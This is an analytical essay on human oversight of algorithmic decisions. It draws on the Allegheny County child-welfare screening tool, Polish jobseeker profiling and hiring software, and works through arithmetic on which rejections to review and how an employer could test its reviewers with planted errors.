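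Some clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The profile depended on what the clerk entered, so a clerk could, for example, choose a different answer during the interview. The client might then get a better profile, and the records would show that the clerk agreed with the computer. A low override rate can therefore hide disagreement as well as carelessness. Workarounds also keep the people running the system from seeing evidence that it is failing, and they help only clients whose clerk is willing to bend the rules.

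Poland's scoring method existed only in the software, not in the law, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The country's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Court, mainly arguing that parliament should have decided which data the system could use. The government then abandoned the system. A similar system in the EU today could count as high-risk under the AI Act.

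### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's call screeners decide which reports about children to investigate. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20. The tool uses county records, such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare or the courts, to predict outcomes such as the child's removal from home. For the highest scores it marks an investigation as "mandatory", but a supervisor can still approve closing the case.

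For more than a year, a fault made some of these scores wrong. Some of the tool's database queries for a family's records returned zero instead of the true figure, so a parent with a criminal record might appear to have none. Most scores were close to what they should have been, but some were many points off.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with corrected ones. Staff investigated 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then decided that more than half of the first group needed services, compared with 15% of the others.

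Staff took the tool into account, so this pattern can't be explained by their ignoring it and relying on their own judgment. Before the county introduced the tool, staff investigated 58% of the cases that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

This is better evidence than most laboratory experiments provide, because trained staff were making real decisions and nobody had planted the wrong scores. But even a corrected score is only a prediction, so departing from a wrong score doesn't guarantee a good decision. More than half of the families marked mandatory by mistake still faced an investigation. Staff compensated for many wrong scores but don't seem to have discovered the fault that caused them, which affected scores until December 2017.

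The county has since updated the tool several times and added a label that recommends closing low-risk cases.

### Race and the decision to investigate

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used it to repeat the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The table shows how many percentage points higher the investigation rate was for Black children than for white children.

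| Who decided | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 9.0 | 7.1 |

The main result held after the correction, but a finding about accuracy did not. The tool alone was more accurate than staff using it in the original data, but slightly less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

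Staff said in interviews that the tool gave too much weight to families' past contact with public services and too little to the allegation. In one case the tool gave the highest possible score, 20, but the caseworker saw no use in investigating the family because the child was already in custody.

Such corrections are sensible, but they may not explain why the gap narrowed. Among children the tool would have flagged for investigation, staff closed the cases of about 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children, according to the original counts. Among those it would have screened out, staff investigated about 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children. So for the same recommendation, staff were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child. The overall gap shrank because staff disagreed with the tool so often. If they had decided every case at random, it would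 have disappeared. The difference within each group doesn't prove bias, since the Black children may have had higher scores or more serious allegations.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the tool without people. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The three researchers instead compare decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and estimate that it reduced a 10.9-point gap by 3.3 points. Their data cover a longer period than the table and count calls rather than children. The overall gap widened again in later years.

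The reduction was greatest for the highest scores, where investigation was usually the default and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case. This complicates the argument for discretion, because staff who were free to depart from a wrong score could also treat similar families differently. Restricting that freedom seems to have made their decisions more equal.

An experiment in another child protection agency supports giving staff a score. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether workers could see one. Access to the score narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children and, as Rittenhouse and colleagues report, reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. But only 4% of the children in contact with that agency were Black, so the result on race may not hold elsewhere.

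### Evidence, workload and the cost of disagreeing

Allegheny County staff could check the score against other evidence. They knew what the caller had said, and they could look up the county's records, which were still correct when the tool's copy was wrong. According to Cheng and colleagues, caseworkers also gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool, which gave them their own judgment to compare with the score.

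In Michigan, the quarterly wage report couldn't show which weeks someone had worked, so an investigator would have learned nothing new by rereading it. In 15% of the reversals announced in May 2017, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision. Calling claimants earlier or waiting longer for information might have prevented some of those accusations.

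Having evidence besides the score isn't enough on its own to make caseworkers override it. Polish clerks met unemployed people in person and still hesitated to change their automated profiles.

Workload can make a conscientious clerk approve automated results she doubts. Suppose she sees 40 people in an eight-hour day, or 12 minutes each. If changing a result takes an extra 15 minutes because she has to write a justification and speak to her manager, four changes take an hour, in which she could have seen five other people. She may then correct only the worst mistakes. More training in spotting errors wouldn't help much, because she already notices the ones she lets through.

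Disagreeing with a score can also be risky for the caseworker. If she moves a client to a better profile and the money spent on them achieves nothing, the change is recorded as her decision, whereas she can blame the computer if she accepts a bad profile. Accepting a bad profile harms the client, who may never learn that the caseworker had doubts.

Allegheny also made it harder to disagree with the software by requiring supervisors to document their reasons for closing a case it had marked mandatory. Supervisors still closed between about a fifth and a third of these cases, depending on the study. A duty to give reasons therefore doesn't necessarily stop people from overruling software.

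Whether staff override a score probably depends on how much harder it is to disagree than to agree. In Allegheny a supervisor read every case anyway, and colleagues often discussed difficult ones across their desks. Agreeing with a high score also created work, because someone had to visit the family. At a cut-off of 15, the tool would have sent 58% of children for investigation, while staff sent slightly under half. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the county was already investigating as many cases as it could, so staff had to reject some of the tool's recommendations.

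If reviewers must justify only reversals, a tired reviewer has a reason to uphold the automated decision. An agency can reduce this incentive by requiring reasons for agreement as well, as Colorado's August draft did.

These explanations are plausible, but the three cases can't show which are correct, because the systems differed in country, purpose and software, and nobody varied the workload or the paperwork while keeping everything else the same. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, points out that earlier research had focused on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their working conditions.

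Allegheny's results may also depend on staff who had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would be as good at noticing a wrong score. If they aren't, an agency's human review could weaken as experienced staff retire, even if its rules and software stay the same.

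## When to call in a reviewer and how to test the review

In Allegheny County a supervisor reads every case. An employer with thousands of applicants may want people to review only some of the software's results, so it has to choose which ones and then find out whether the reviews improve anything. Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for organising this kind of oversight, developed from a 2025 research seminar. They applied it to air traffic control, insulin delivery, medical diagnosis and hiring, where their example is software that scores video interviews.

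### Overseeing a video interview

Applicants record themselves answering interview questions. One part of the software transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, gives each person a fit score from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview, though she may ignore them. The software is known to make transcription mistakes when the sound is poor, and it makes more of them when the applicant's first language isn't English. These mistakes can lower the score.

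The framework divides the job of catching such faults among three layers of people.

| Layer | Overseer | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Each applicant's sound quality, transcription errors and accent | Ignore the score and assess the applicant herself |
| Systemic | Technician | Benchmarks and fairness measures across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the software |
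| Compliance | Compliance officer | Problems that the others report | Judge whether they are fairness issues, stop the software, suggest a fix |

Suppose an applicant whose first language is Portuguese records her answers beside a busy road and scores 31. A warning tool alerts the hiring manager to the poor sound, so the manager watches the video, finds the answers good and ignores the score. The manager needs the recording because the transcript would show only bad answers. Recruiters who review CVs can have the same problem. Punzi and colleagues say that information is hard to extract from CVs because applicants write and lay them out so differently. A recruiter who sees only the extracted version can't tell what the software lost.

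The technician can't help this applicant, but he may notice that scores have dropped for non-native speakers and stop the software before it misjudges others. The compliance officer relies on reports from the technician and the manager. If the manager sets the score aside without telling anyone, the fault remains for the next applicant, so her duty to report matters as much as her power to ignore the score.

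The example has some gaps. Measuring a transcription error rate normally requires a correct transcript for comparison, which nobody has for a new applicant, so the warning tool can only estimate the rate. The overseers have no fixed threshold for stopping the software and rely on their training and discretion. While working through the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues noticed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. They also acknowledge that faults may go unnoticed when there are many applicants and little time. The applicant in the example also has no way to tell anyone about the road.

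The researchers completed the example themselves, so it can't show whether overseers who use the framework catch more errors.

### Which rejections to review

The hiring manager in the example has to consider whether each applicant's score is usable. An employer could instead review only the scores near the cut-off, or only the rejections that applicants ask it to review.

Suppose the software rejects 6,000 applicants, and 300 of those rejections are wrong. Reviewers wrongly reverse 2% of the correct rejections they see, whichever cases they review. If they review all 6,000, they correct only 20% of the errors. If they review only the 1,200 cases nearest the cut-off, which contain 150 of the errors, they correct half of those 150. If review is on request, 10% of both the rightly and the wrongly rejected applicants ask for it, and reviewers correct 60% of the errors they see because the applicants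 explain what happened.

| Trigger for review | Reviews | Errors corrected | Correct rejections reversed | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Every rejection | 6,000 | 60 | 114 | 354 |
| Scores near the cut-off | 1,200 | 75 | 21 | 246 |
| On request | 600 | 18 | 11 | 293 |

Reviewing every rejection is worse than reviewing none, because there are 19 correct rejections for every wrong one, and mistakenly reversing even 2% of the correct ones adds more errors than the review removes. To reduce errors overall, reviewers would have to correct more than 38% of the wrong rejections. Near the cut-off, where wrong rejections are more common, correcting 14% would be enough.

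The assumption that reviewers do worse with more files is a guess, but a reasonable one if the budget is fixed. In 300 hours, they could spend 15 minutes on each file near the cut-off or three minutes on each of the 6,000 files.

Changing the assumptions changes the ranking. This table shows the wrong decisions left in each case.

| Assumptions | Every rejection | Near the cut-off | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
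| As above | 354 | 246 | 293 |
| Reviewers correct half the errors they see under every trigger | 264 | 246 | 296 |
| The same, and they reverse only 1% of correct rejections | 207 | 236 | 291 |
| As above, but errors are spread evenly across all scores | 354 | 293 | 293 |
| As above, but 40% of wrongly rejected applicants ask for review | 354 | 246 | 239 |

Reviewing everything becomes the best choice if reviewers stay careful and seldom reverse a correct rejection. That probably requires many more staff.

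Reviewing only scores near the cut-off catches close calls but misses errors that push a score far from it. The applicant who recorded her answers beside a road scored 31, so if the cut-off is 60, nobody would review her file. The warning about poor sound is a better trigger for transcription faults, because it gives a reason to doubt the score.

Review on request works better than review near the cut-off once about 37% of wrongly rejected applicants ask for it, if only 10% of other rejected applicants do. Reaching that rate would take a clear notice and an easy process. For comparison, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024.

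The tables also count both kinds of mistake as equally bad. In hiring, a wrong reversal may mean the employer spends half an hour on an extra interview, while a wrong rejection may mean the applicant loses a job. If a wrong rejection counts as twice as bad as a wrong reversal, reviewing everything becomes the best choice under the assumptions in the second row. A lender may consider a wrong approval worse, since the loan can end in default.

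A deployer can combine triggers. Colorado's law will generally require a review on request, so an employer there is deciding which other rejections to check. But every arrangement in the tables leaves more than 200 wrong decisions. If fixing the transcription eliminated half of the 300 errors, only 150 would remain, even with no review.

### Tools for better review

A reviewer who records her own view before seeing the score can then compare the two. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that prompting people to make a preliminary decision first can improve the decisions they make with an algorithm, citing two studies, one of them his own with Chen. Recording a view first is the best supported of the tools described here, but it takes time because the reviewer has to read the whole file before she gets any help. It works only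 partly on appeal, because she already knows that the company refused the applicant, but the company can still hide the score and any colleague's reasons until she has written down her view.

A second reviewer may catch errors the first one missed, but the benefit depends just as much on the rule for settling disagreements. None of the hiring and lending experiments described earlier tested this, so the case for a second reviewer rests on arithmetic. Suppose two people each correct half the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of correct rejections, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either of them can reverse a rejection, together they correct 75% of the errors and wrongly reverse about 4% of the correct rejections. If both have to agree to a reversal, they correct only 25% of the errors and make almost no wrong reversals.

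Reviewers' mistakes are usually related. Two people who read the same garbled transcript will probably both miss the error, and a second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion may follow it. Each may also relax because the other is checking, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed in their hiring example.

The evidence for limiting caseloads is indirect. Cigna's doctors spent too little time on their denials, but that doesn't show how much better they would have done with ten minutes per case. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for quickly accepting an AI's output, so a limit of 30 files a day would achieve little if the manager still praised whoever finished first.

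Training seems to help less than lawmakers hope. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system. Colorado's law requires training, but a company there shouldn't treat it as proof that its reviewers catch errors.

A company can plant errors in some files to test whether reviewers notice them, much as the Washington experiment included a plainly unqualified candidate. Reviewers might also stay alert if they know that some files are tests, but the studies described here don't establish that. The company has to remove each planted file before anyone acts on it.

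Audits of past reviews use real cases. Green suggests tracking overrides to check for racial disparities, as some agencies have done. But an audit of overrides alone can't find the errors that reviewers let through. In the first table, reviewers reverse 96 rejections near the cut-off, 21 of them wrongly. Auditing all 96 would reveal those 21, but not the 75 errors among the 1,104 rejections they approved. A random sample of 200 approved rejections would contain about 14 of those errors, enough to show a problem.

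### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green doubts that better tools can make human oversight work. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms and found three approaches: restricting solely automated decisions, stressing that officials keep their discretion, and requiring "meaningful" human input. He argues that none has good evidence behind it, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make decisions worse by overriding it.

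His second objection is that oversight rules make bad tools look acceptable. If officials worry that a tool is inaccurate, the promise of a human check lets them adopt it without fixing it. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same sentence without the score. Green points out that if a score is not allowed to change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it is allowed to, the worries about its accuracy remain.

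Oversight rules also shift blame towards junior staff. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the software companies more responsible than the detective, because they had chosen to use such a system. Austria's employment service also used its staff to deflect criticism. It praised its algorithm's precision but called the algorithm merely a "second opinion" when critics pointed to its limitations.

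Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would first ask whether the decision suits an algorithm, since some uses should be off limits and others need too much individual judgment. If the agency plans to have people oversee the algorithm, it would have to show that they can. It would run laboratory tests, first with members of the public, who are quicker to recruit, and then with the staff who would do the job. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides after a public meeting.

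He complained that no policy he found defined meaningful oversight. Colorado's 2026 law now does, but neither it nor Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum for how many errors a reviewer should catch.

Green's reading of the evidence is probably too gloomy for some settings. He mentions the Allegheny staff who overrode many wrong scores, but gives more weight to studies in which people did badly. His remedy also fits government better than business, because a private employer has no council to approve its hiring software. A laboratory test can't reproduce a backlog or an impatient manager, so staff who pass it may still rubber-stamp decisions a year later. Green recognises this and wants agencies to keep monitoring staff after adopting a tool.

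He doesn't propose leaving decisions to the software instead. Research on hiring gives little basis for that. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works on recruitment systems, and none established that software could safely make final hiring decisions on its own.

### The right to contest a decision

Green also criticises rights to human review after a decision. He argues that they put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use them, and that a remedy can come too late. The low appeal rates for insurance denials support his argument.

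Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should have a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules on the system as a whole. They base this right on due process, the principle that someone who faces a serious decision should get a fair procedure. They observe that American proposals have focused on controlling systems in advance, whereas the EU also gives individuals a right to contest some decisions.

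Laws that let people contest a decision vary in two ways. They range from precise rules, such as a 45-day deadline for an answer, to flexible standards, such as Colorado's duty to offer a review if it is "commercially reasonable." They also range from procedure to substance. A law can give an applicant a hearing without specifying what would entitle her to win, or it can also give her a right to a particular result, such as the correction of a false record. If a right consists only of a vague procedure, a company can easily satisfy it with a quick look at the score.

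The right to appeal addresses a weakness in Green's proposal. An agency can test a tool on thousands of past cases and still not foresee a borrower's illness or an applicant's noisy recording, which the person affected can point out on appeal. Even if few people appeal, those who do have a procedure that doesn't depend on a regulator noticing the problem.

*Challenging the Machine*, a report on government AI by Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), points out that individual challenges can also reveal systemic errors. But people who never complained benefit only if someone then checks their files for the same fault. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes group rights to contest AI systems, which could reduce the burden on individuals. A union, for instance, might challenge the transcription on behalf of every applicant whose transcript contained errors.

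Green's objection is strongest against a government that offers appeals as a reason not to test its software. Kaminski and Urban don't make that argument, and a legislature can require both appeals and testing. An appeal still depends on a reviewer who can recognise a mistake, so a company that offers appeals needs the evidence Green asks for.

### A test for a company's own reviewers

Gaube and colleagues warn that it is hard to test whether oversight meets legal requirements, because the criteria are difficult to make measurable. A company can still measure whether its reviewers leave applicants better or worse off.

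Suppose an employer's reviewers handle 1,500 real rejections over two months. The employer adds 100 planted errors to the queue. To make them, it takes the applications of people it hired who proved good at the job and who agreed to this use, changes the identifying details, and attaches failing scores. Some of the planted files contain a garbled transcript along with a clear recording. Reviewers know about the test but not which files are planted, and they have their usual workload. For half of the planted files, the screen hides the score until the reviewer has recorded a view.

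A separate panel then re-examines every real rejection that the reviewers reversed, mixed with a random 300 that they upheld. The panel doesn't see the scores or the reviewers' decisions. Its answers may be wrong, and Zhao and Wei caution against treating agreement between people as the truth. The panel should therefore rely on facts it can check wherever possible, such as whether the applicant has the required licence.

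In a hypothetical test, the reviewers correct 30 of the 100 planted errors. They also reverse 51 real rejections, and the panel agrees with 23 and disagrees with 28. The panel then checks 300 of the 1,449 rejections the reviewers upheld and finds 11 errors, which suggests about 53 errors among all 1,449.

These reviewers fail the test because they made more wrong reversals than right ones. The gap between 23 and 28 is small enough to be chance, but the employer has no evidence that the review helps, and Green would put the burden of proof on the employer. Counting only the planted errors would have made the review look better, because the reviewers corrected 30% of them but also reversed correct rejections.

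The employer should decide what counts as failure before it sees the results. It might accept more wrong reversals if an extra interview costs little, but it would have trouble defending any of these results:

| Result | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Wrong reversals equal or outnumber right ones | The review doesn't reduce the number of wrong decisions |
| Reviewers reverse planted errors about as rarely as correct rejections | They can't tell the two apart |
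| They correct 20% of errors when they see the score first and 40% when they don't | They defer to the score |
| They correct far fewer errors for one sex, race or language group | The review adds its own discrimination |
| They uphold planted errors without opening the recording or application | They are rubber-stamping |

Small differences may be due to chance. If reviewers correct 30 of 100 planted errors, their true correction rate could plausibly be between about 21% and 40%, and the uncertainty is greater for each group within the 100. An employer with few vacancies may have to run the test longer or share it with other companies that use the same software. The planted files also come from people the company once chose to hire, so the test may miss good applicants of a kind the company has always rejected.

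If reviewers do much better in the test before they see the score, the employer can hide it from them at first. If they never open the recordings, the employer should look at their workload and targets before blaming them. If they still can't tell wrong rejections from correct ones, the employer should repair the software or stop using it for rejections. It should then repeat the test, and again whenever the software or staff change substantially.

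In this example, the panel will also have found 11 real applicants whom both the software and a reviewer wrongly rejected. The employer should reopen their applications and, if the errors have a common cause, look for other applicants affected by it.
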